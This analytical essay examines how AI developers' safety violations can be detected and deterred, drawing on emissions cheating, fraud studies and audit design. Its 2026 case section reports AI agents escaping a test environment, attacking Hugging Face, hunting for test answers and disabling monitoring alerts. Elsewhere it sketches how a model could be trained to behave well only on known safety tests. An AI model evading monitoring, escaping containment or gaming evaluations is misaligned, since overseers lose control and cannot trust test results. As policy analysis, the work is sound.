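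A later evaluation found a similar pattern, but at different sites. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that, at sites that monitored one day in three, pollution from 2014 to 2020 was about 9 percent higher on days without monitoring. Zou had found no significant gap at such sites. The inspectors' results for sites that monitored one day in six were inconclusive. The inspectors estimated pollution by combining satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so their estimates were a less independent check on the monitors than Zou's.

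The inspectors examined sites one at a time and found that 36 percent of those with part-time schedules had worse air on their days off, compared with 4 percent of those meant to operate daily. They found no proof of cheating at any particular site, and industry representatives had told the EPA that adjusting production to the monitors would not be profitable. The EPA still agreed to stop publishing the schedule and to screen for suspicious patterns.

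Hiding the schedule won't help if companies can see the monitor's readings as they come in. Texas officials gave one company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions to keep the recorded pollution down. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants the same access, then withdrew it after a similar allegation.

The agencies that run air-quality monitors can also switch them off for maintenance when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. In a preliminary analysis, the EPA found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitoring sites had more missing data on high-pollution days than on other days. EPA officials would probably not notice this pattern in routine audits. In one audit of the San Francisco Bay Area, officials looked closely at about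 20 data points, while the EPA Office of Inspector General estimated that the local agency had submitted about 446,000 for fine particles alone.

Constant monitoring leaves companies no unmonitored days on which to break the rules, and it can be affordable. According to EPA figures from 1993, monitoring a site cost $21,000 a year for one day in six and $41,000 a year for every day. The equivalent for AI is a log that the developer can't edit, with every test and every change to a safeguard recorded as it happens. An annual inspection on a date agreed in advance would be closer to the old one-day-in-six schedule.

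### Volkswagen's test software

Counties can change their air quality by only a few percent at short notice, but a company that controls a whole product can change its test results by much more. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

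Regulators had tested and approved the cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and found that two, both Volkswagens, emitted far more than the limit. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit organisation, had commissioned the work and was not looking for fraud. Zou cites this work as one of the rare cases in which researchers measured pollution themselves and compared it directly with the official results.

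The researchers published their findings in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. By then it had sold cars with the deceptive software for about seven years and installed it in about 11 million vehicles worldwide.

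The affair cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, much of it for buying back cars and compensating their owners. That was about 14 percent of its 2015 revenue, almost five times the 3 percent ceiling on fines in the EU's AI Act. Yet the risk of such a loss did not deter the people who approved the software, perhaps because they thought nobody would test the cars on the road.

An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to refuse dangerous requests when they are worded like those in a well-known safety test, but not when users word them differently. It could also relax a safeguard once the evaluators have left. The EU has a partial defence against the first tactic, since the Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of its evaluators' activity, so that the developer can't see their questions and prepare the model for them.

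Volkswagen's case also supports requiring approval before release. Regulators withheld approval for the next model without having to prove fraud in court first, and the delay hurt Volkswagen more than it hurt them. But the test used for the original approval had failed to detect the cheating software, so approval based on a predictable test is not enough.

### How much fraud nobody finds

Volkswagen's deception eventually became public, but studies of known cases leave out the companies that were never caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there are by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms. Andersen collapsed after a scandal at its client Enron in late 2001, and the large listed companies it had audited, about a fifth of the total, all needed a new auditor. Journalists, investors and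 the new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds at these companies.

Suppose that before the scandal the same share *f* of companies was committing fraud regardless of auditor, and that the extra scrutiny then exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Fraud would have been exposed at a share *f* of those clients and a share *d* × *f* of other companies, where *d* is the usual probability of detecting a fraud. Dividing the second share by the first gives *d*. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says that the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies, which makes *d* about one third.

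The best estimate is that 33 percent of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The estimate depends on the definition of fraud, ranging from 29 percent for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52 percent for cases in which the US securities regulator took formal action. This implies that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because companies usually settle such cases out of court.

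The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than others. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. If those clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the detection rate would be 50 percent instead of 33. The new auditors probably missed some frauds, which would make the 33 percent estimate too high. If they found only 80 percent of all frauds, the usual detection rate would be about 27 percent.

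These figures are the chances that a fraud is ever detected, so they are not directly comparable with *q*, the chance of detection in one year. If a 33 percent chance were spread evenly over five years, *q* would be about 7.7 percent, so the 5 percent in the earlier examples is not unusually pessimistic. At 7.7 percent, the $20 billion developer that gains $3.85 million by skipping a test would need to face a penalty of about $50 million.

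A hidden violation at an AI developer is probably less likely to be detected than fraud at a listed company. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, and investors can make money by exposing a fraud. Even so, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that detection of reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 depended heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators, not mainly on investors, auditors or the securities regulator. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward.

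### Publicity as a sanction

An authority can deter further violations by publicizing the ones it detects. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began to issue press releases about employers whose fines exceeded roughly $40,000. Employers just above and just below this cutoff had committed similar violations, so Matthew Johnson could compare workplaces near each group. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much.

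Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their workers would respond. Publicity would therefore have some effect in AI, where skilled employees are hard to replace and may care about safety. A press release about one workplace can influence many others that would otherwise hear nothing about it. But there are far fewer frontier developers to influence, and they already follow news about each other closely, so they may learn less from an official announcement.

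Publicity may also have strengthened the EPA's enforcement. The agency kept an internal "watch list" of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, but reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it. Local politicians and environmental groups then appear to have put more pressure on the plants, according to research that Blundell and colleagues cite. This may be one reason why the label was a greater burden on plants than the fines. The EPA abolished the list in 2014.

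The cost of exposure can be much larger for financial fraud. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a company loses 25 percent of its stock market value when a fraud comes to light. An AI developer might lose much less over a skipped test, because its investors would not have been misled about its profits and some might have approved of the earlier release. In a disputable case, publicity could also harm a company unfairly if the authority named it before deciding whether its safeguard was too weak.

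### What an AI inspector would have to work with

In each of these cases, somebody had a source of evidence that the company did not fully control. AI authorities have weaker equivalents.

| Case | Source of evidence | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| American factories | Emission tests and numerical limits | Safety tests, often judged against terms the developer chose |
| Plants in Gujarat | The regulator's knowledge of likely polluters | Little enforcement history so far |
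| Unmonitored days | A satellite that measured the air every day | Records of computing use, which reveal little about its purpose |
| Volkswagen | Cars that anyone could buy and test | Released models, but not models in internal use |
| Accounting fraud | New auditors, employees and journalists | Employees and outside evaluators with limited access |

Released models are the easiest for outsiders to check. Researchers can buy access to one and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims, just as they could buy a Volkswagen and test its emissions. They can discover that a filter has stopped working without the developer's permission. But they may be unable to tell whether the developer knew about the weakness before release, and the laws more clearly punish omitting a test result or making a misleading statement than releasing a model with such a weakness.

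Inspectors can buy a car and test it, but they cannot do the same with an AI system that a company uses only internally. *Certified Safe* recommends more research on tracking and detecting the use of computing power. Such tracking might reveal a large training run that a developer had not declared, but it would not reveal a cancelled safety test, which uses no computing power, or a safeguard that somebody had switched off.

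## How violations by AI developers came to light in 2026

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group had no inside access and based its accusation on comparing OpenAI's safety framework with the safety report for a new model. The most serious case of the year came to light when Hugging Face told OpenAI about a cyberattack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out. By early December no authority had announced a finding that a developer had broken an AI safety law, so the cases remain allegations, except for facts the companies have admitted.

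### An "ambiguous" promise about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

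Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". The framework could be read as requiring the safeguards before internal use of any model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

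OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson said the model had not shown such autonomy on these tests and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI had been more cautious about cybersecurity. It classed the model as High in that area because it could not rule out that level of capability, although it had no definitive evidence of it. If it had applied the same rule to autonomy, the safeguards would probably have been necessary. OpenAI could answer that the evidence was different, because the model had passed all its cybersecurity thresholds but had not shown long-range autonomy on the substitute tests.

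The two sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use, but only after it happened, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the report its framework requires on internal safeguards. They disagree about whether that requirement applied, which makes this a disputable violation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. Gallagher names two other commentators who agreed, and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

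The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials examined the claim and rejected it or never examined it. Confidentiality can protect a company that has done nothing wrong, but it also keeps other developers from learning how the state interprets the law.

### Three models without risk tiers

In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

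*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations over the year. The evidence was public, since anyone could search the three safety reports for a tier.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It called that framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. But the Midas Project says that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had published no other rating for that category.

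This claim is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing tiers do not prove it, because OpenAI may have assigned tiers and kept them private. In that case, the question is whether its published summary was deficient. If OpenAI never assigned any, it did not do what it promised in its framework. An authority could find out by asking for the internal assessments, without testing a model or interpreting the word "robust".

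The Midas Project could make this claim because OpenAI's framework named four categories and three tiers. A vaguer framework would have given it nothing to compare. The number of accusations against each company may therefore partly reflect how precisely the company writes its framework.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on difficult problems. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

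The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that additional evaluations had confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model from the start, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced model for seven days.

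The jump in performance and the timing make this plausible, but outsiders can't see which model answers their questions. Google may also have kept its promise to evaluate by running the additional evaluations, even if it published nothing about them. Whether Google violated SB 53 would depend on whether the framework was the one it uses to satisfy the law and whether the update counted as a new model. Google's release records would probably be enough to settle the factual part. Gallagher doesn't mention any authority taking action.

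xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is accused of breaking its own limit on dishonesty. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks on its own.

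Even here, where one number was plainly above another, xAI could argue about what its rule covered. No state could have fined the company in any case, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The framework was a voluntary commitment xAI had made at an international summit in Seoul.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just under the limit. A one-point margin means little on its own. If a test had 1,000 independent questions, random variation alone could move a score near 50 percent by about three points in either direction. A developer could run the test several times and report the best result. There is no evidence that xAI did so, but a framework with a numerical limit should also fix how many times the company runs the test and which result counts.

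### Anthropic changes the rule

Anthropic's case involves no broken promise. The company endorsed SB 53, then published the thinner framework described earlier to comply with it. It kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026 it released version 3.0 of that policy, which dropped its central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

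Everyone could see the change to Anthropic's voluntary policy because the company published it. But the state had nothing to penalise, so higher fines and better inspections would have made no difference. The law enforces a separate framework, not the voluntary policy, and a developer may change even that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

Gallagher considers this the most important of the cases, though not the worst, because it reveals a kind of failure that current laws can't address. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In Anthropic's defence, an open change lets employees, customers and legislators respond, which they can't do if a company quietly ignores its policy. If the old commitment put staff under pressure to declare models safe, as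 Karnofsky said, a weaker one might also produce more honest assessments, though outsiders can't check whether it has.

The legal difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is largely one of timing. In the safety report for a model it was already releasing, OpenAI explained what it had meant by its framework and said it would clarify the wording in later versions. If it had published the clarified framework a month earlier, the Midas Project would have had little basis for an accusation, even though the model and its safeguards would have been the same. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low standard for this reason. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

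### A victim informs the developer

In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

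OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If OpenAI ignored the signs, a larger penalty might have changed its decision. But if it missed them, it did not know it had a decision to make, so a penalty could have helped only by persuading it to monitor its agents better beforehand.

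Hugging Face had the skills and the motive to detect an intruder, but other victims might not have noticed one. The state's complaint also lists attacks by OpenAI's agents on informational websites and on foreign government databases that hold health information. An authority that relies on victims to report violations will hear mostly about harm to organisations with good security teams, and won't hear about dangerous tests that injured nobody.

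California said the break-in fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That fits the statute, which counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted Wiener's broader original bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

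In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had also asked the state to strengthen it. OpenAI may have changed its mind, wanted to shape rules that were coming anyway, or wanted to bind competitors to the same standard. The state's later accusations do not depend on OpenAI's motive.

Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The public learned of the summer's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI largely because the companies announced them, although in OpenAI's case a victim already knew.

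### From inquiry to lawsuit in California

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

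Other American authorities got involved at about the same time. In *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a Reuters report of an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that included OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official at the agency called it the first formal US enforcement action over AI agents that had escaped control. Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that asked OpenAI for information about the break-in. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that these inquiries grew while companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

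On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. The unfair competition claim is based largely on the allegation that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring, when it knew that its safeguards were insufficient and was not following its own internal policies. The nuisance claim alleges a danger to everyone whose computers are connected to the internet. Neither claim requires the state to show that the break-in was a reportable incident under SB 53.

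The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

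OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a process for disclosing further incidents. OpenAI also said that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

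That last point contradicts the allegation of obstruction, and a court will have to decide between them. In the published statement OpenAI neither disputed the figure of 80 nor explained why it had disclosed only some of the incidents. It may have had an innocent reason, such as that some incidents were trivial or that it was still investigating them, but the state can't check this without the details it says OpenAI withheld.

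The state went from announcing an investigation to issuing a subpoena to filing a lawsuit in about two and a half months. This resembles an enforcement pyramid, but the Attorney General had to build it from powers outside SB 53. The inquiry also worked somewhat like the reviews of past conduct discussed earlier. One detected incident led officials to ask about others, and they learned of dozens unknown to the public.

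The remedies also differ from SB 53's. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so a court would have to count 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum for a single violation. It might reach that number if it counted each misleading statement to each user separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That alone would deter little, because a company that authorities rarely catch would keep most of its gains. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more, because it would apply to future tests whether or not anyone detected a problem in them.

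### The EU asks questions

On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to many providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative before August and now expected companies to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the authorities, so it saw this change from the companies' side.

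Requests like these do not depend on a tip or an accident. They are good at revealing missing documentation or the failure to appoint a representative, but are less likely to reveal an omitted test, because the company writes the answers.

In October the office separately asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers contested the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research activities, and both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened.

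On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) carried the same news a day later, but it cited Chinese state television, which had cited American media, so it does not independently confirm the plan. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

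Bloomberg's sources suggested that, despite the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The case would then concern the company's risk management instead of the experiment itself. If the Commission or a court rejects this argument, the AI Act would do little to regulate experimental models while a company is testing them, even though those were the models that broke into other organisations' systems.

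### Who noticed

| Route of discovery | Case | Evidence | Known response of authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog compared public documents | OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Framework and safety report | California would not confirm or deny an investigation |
| Watchdog compared public documents | OpenAI: no risk tiers for three models | Framework and safety reports | None reported |
| Watchdog drew an inference | Google: Deep Think update | Test scores and the date of the next release | None reported |
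| Watchdog compared a score with a limit | xAI: honesty threshold | Framework and test result | None reported; before SB 53 took effect |
| Company announced it | Anthropic: weaker scaling policy | The new policy | None reported; no alleged violation |
| Victim informed the company | OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | The victim's own investigation | California investigation, subpoena and lawsuit; EU request |
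| Company disclosed it | Anthropic: Claude's attacks on three organisations | The company's account | EU request |
| Officials asked after another incident | OpenAI: more than 80 alleged losses of control | The company's answers to investigators | Part of California's lawsuit |

The watchdog's cases all concern promises that companies had published, and none led to a publicly known penalty. The authorities responded most strongly to an attack on another company, which was not a reportable incident under SB 53. No routine inspection is known to have uncovered any of these cases, and the news reports do not credit an employee with exposing one.

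### Why the known cases do not reveal the detection probability

The number of detected violations in a year depends on both how many occurred and the chance of detecting each one, so a list like this can't show by itself how well detection works. Six detected violations would be expected from 12 violations with a 50 percent chance of detection, or from 600 with a 1 percent chance. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty per violation would be $500,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

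A change in the number of cases is also hard to interpret. Suppose developers commit 20 violations one year and outsiders detect 20 percent of them, then developers commit 40 the next year and outsiders detect 10 percent. Both years produce four cases, even though violations doubled. A rise in cases could come from worse behaviour, more watchdogs, or frameworks with more specific promises.

The known cases are also a biased sample. A missing risk tier is much easier to find than a missing test result, so most known cases will be of the first kind even if the second is more common. Some of the cases may not be violations. Detection, as defined at the start, requires proof as well as suspicion, and by that standard nobody had yet publicly detected a violation of SB 53.

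California's figures for OpenAI come closest to giving the missing total. If the company knew of more than 80 losses of control and had disclosed 27, the public knew about at most 34 percent of those. OpenAI may also have missed some. According to Boone, it reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that evaluation organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to restrain those models. If OpenAI noticed half of its losses of control, the public knew about at most 17 percent of them.

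But a loss of control isn't necessarily a violation. The 34 percent figure measures how much one company chose to disclose, partly while under investigation, so it doesn't show how likely an authority would have been to find the incidents without the company's help.

Researchers sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a watchdog finds six violations, an inspector finds ten, and three are on both lists. The inspector found half of the watchdog's cases, so if every violation was equally easy to find, the inspector's ten would also be half of all violations, making the total 20. For AI developers, this method would probably underestimate the total, because both searchers would start with the same public documents and find the same easy cases, and both might miss an omitted test.

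Dyck and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty in their study of corporate fraud because Arthur Andersen's collapse brought intense scrutiny to a group of companies. A thorough audit of a developer's past year could serve a similar purpose. If the audit found 20 violations and outsiders had already proved two of them, the earlier detection rate for that company would be 10 percent, or lower if the auditors also missed some.

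## Ways to raise the chance of detection

A thorough annual audit that developers expected would raise the chance of detection, as well as measure how many violations outsiders had missed. Authorities could also reward confession, protect employees who report violations, or place evaluators inside companies.

How far detection has to rise depends on what a violation is worth. A fine *F* deters a violation that gains *g* only if the detection probability is at least *g*/*F*. For the early releases in the earlier examples, the minimums are:

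| Early release | Gain | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | Fine of 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, $500 million company | $96,000 | 9.6% | 3.2% | 0.64% |
| One week, $20 billion company | $3.85 million | Never enough | Never enough | 0.64% |
| Four weeks, $20 billion company | $154 million | Never enough | Never enough | 26% |

With better detection, the EU's maximum fine could therefore deter even a valuable four-week head start. The state fines are too small to deter a $20 billion company even if detection is certain, but a company that is caught may also lose customers and face lawsuits. If those losses came to $20 million, they and California's $1 million fine would together deter the one-week release at a detection probability of about 18 percent ($3.85 million ÷ $21 million).

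### What a yearly audit can find

From 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the state's AI safety law and the internal controls it uses to comply. The auditor must describe every deviation it finds and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Skipping the audit is easy to detect and can itself cost the developer $1 million.

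An auditor rarely has time to check every safety control, such as a filter on weapons questions or a rule about who may approve a release. It might pick eight of a developer's 20 controls at random and have an 80 percent chance of spotting a fault in any control it inspects. Its chance of finding a given fault would then be 8/20 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If the fault persists and three auditors work independently, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 1 − 0.68³, or 69 percent.

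With a 32 percent chance of detection each year, rising fines would also start to matter. The third detection would come after a little over nine years on average, compared with 60 years at 5 percent. A penalty due at that point would keep 44 percent of its weight instead of 3.7 percent.

If the three auditors do not choose independently and all inspect the same eight of the 20 controls, they will almost certainly find a fault in one of those eight but never find one in the other 12, so the overall chance of detection is only 40 percent. Rotating through the controls would cover all 20 within three years, but the developer would know that a control inspected this year was probably safe from inspection next year.

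The 80 percent figure also depends on the auditor seeing honest records. If the developer leaves a test out of the logs it hands over, the auditor might have a 10 percent chance of noticing. One audit would then find the omission 4 percent of the time, and three audits would find it 12 percent of the time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much an audit depends on the company's word. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, auditors assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the audit's conclusions.

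They recommend the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, as a baseline for the industry, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. This is the main limit on what Illinois can expect in 2028. Auditors can probably catch a careless developer, but catching one that sets out to deceive them would require an audit that nobody could yet perform in January 2026.

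Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. If a team switches off a safeguard for two months of the year, an auditor who checks the live system on one random day has a 17 percent chance of finding it off. Brundage and colleagues would use occasional deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring for things that change quickly. They would also start a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

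### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason not to find too many violations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an earlier experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

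Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements made auditors honest. The repeat measurements would be the hardest to copy in AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. They could still check the factual parts of each other's work, such as whether a test took place and what score it produced.

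In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, who must be independent and have expertise in frontier model safety. The developer can still look for a lenient one. If each qualified auditor has a 30 percent chance of being lenient, a developer that approaches three of them has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, and standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, and for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

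A legislature could fairly easily create a central fund like Gujarat's. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, and the state could use a similar fee to pay auditors it appoints. The shortage of auditors would be harder to solve. If only three firms are qualified and each also sells other services to developers, random assignment will not make them independent.

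### Where a developer would hide a violation

The 32 percent chance of detection in the sampling example assumes that the fault is in a random place. That may well be true of an accidental fault, but a developer that breaks a rule deliberately can choose the place. If the auditor always inspects the four most dangerous controls and spreads its other four inspections over the remaining 16, a violation has an 80 percent chance of detection in a dangerous control and a 20 percent chance elsewhere. A developer that could save the same amount of money either way would put the violation in one of the other 16 controls.

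The auditor's plan may still be right, because a violation in a less dangerous place does less harm. But adding more checks to a well-guarded control won't deter a violation that the developer can move elsewhere. The auditor does better to inspect each control in proportion to how much the developer would gain by violating it, so that no control is more attractive to violate than the others. The same applies to whole parts of a company. If inspectors examine released models closely and never look at internal ones, a developer in a hurry will save time by breaking the rules on the internal ones.

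Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove a related result about regulators that can only observe how a model behaves. They ask when a regulator can design terms that make every non-compliant provider stay out of the market and every compliant one enter. It can do so only if mixing non-compliant models never produces something that counts as compliant. (In mathematical terms, the set of non-compliant patterns of evidence has to be closed and convex.)

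A checklist can easily fail this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 75 percent of dangerous requests about biology and more than 75 percent of those about hacking. One model refuses 95 percent for biology but 60 percent for hacking, and another does the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the service refuses 77.5 percent in both categories and passes, although neither model has improved.

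To exclude every such mixture, the regulator would have to require an average above 87.5 percent across the two categories. It would then reject an honest developer whose single model refuses 80 percent in each category. An inspector with access to the developer's systems could avoid this problem by checking whether the service contains two models.

### Auditing a promise that means little

Audit findings also depend on how specific the rule is. Two developers might both have filters that stop 97 of every 100 attacks, but one promised in its safety framework to stop 99, and the other promised "robust" filters. The same auditor would report a deviation at the first company and probably none at the second. A developer that expects audits therefore has one more reason to write a vague framework.

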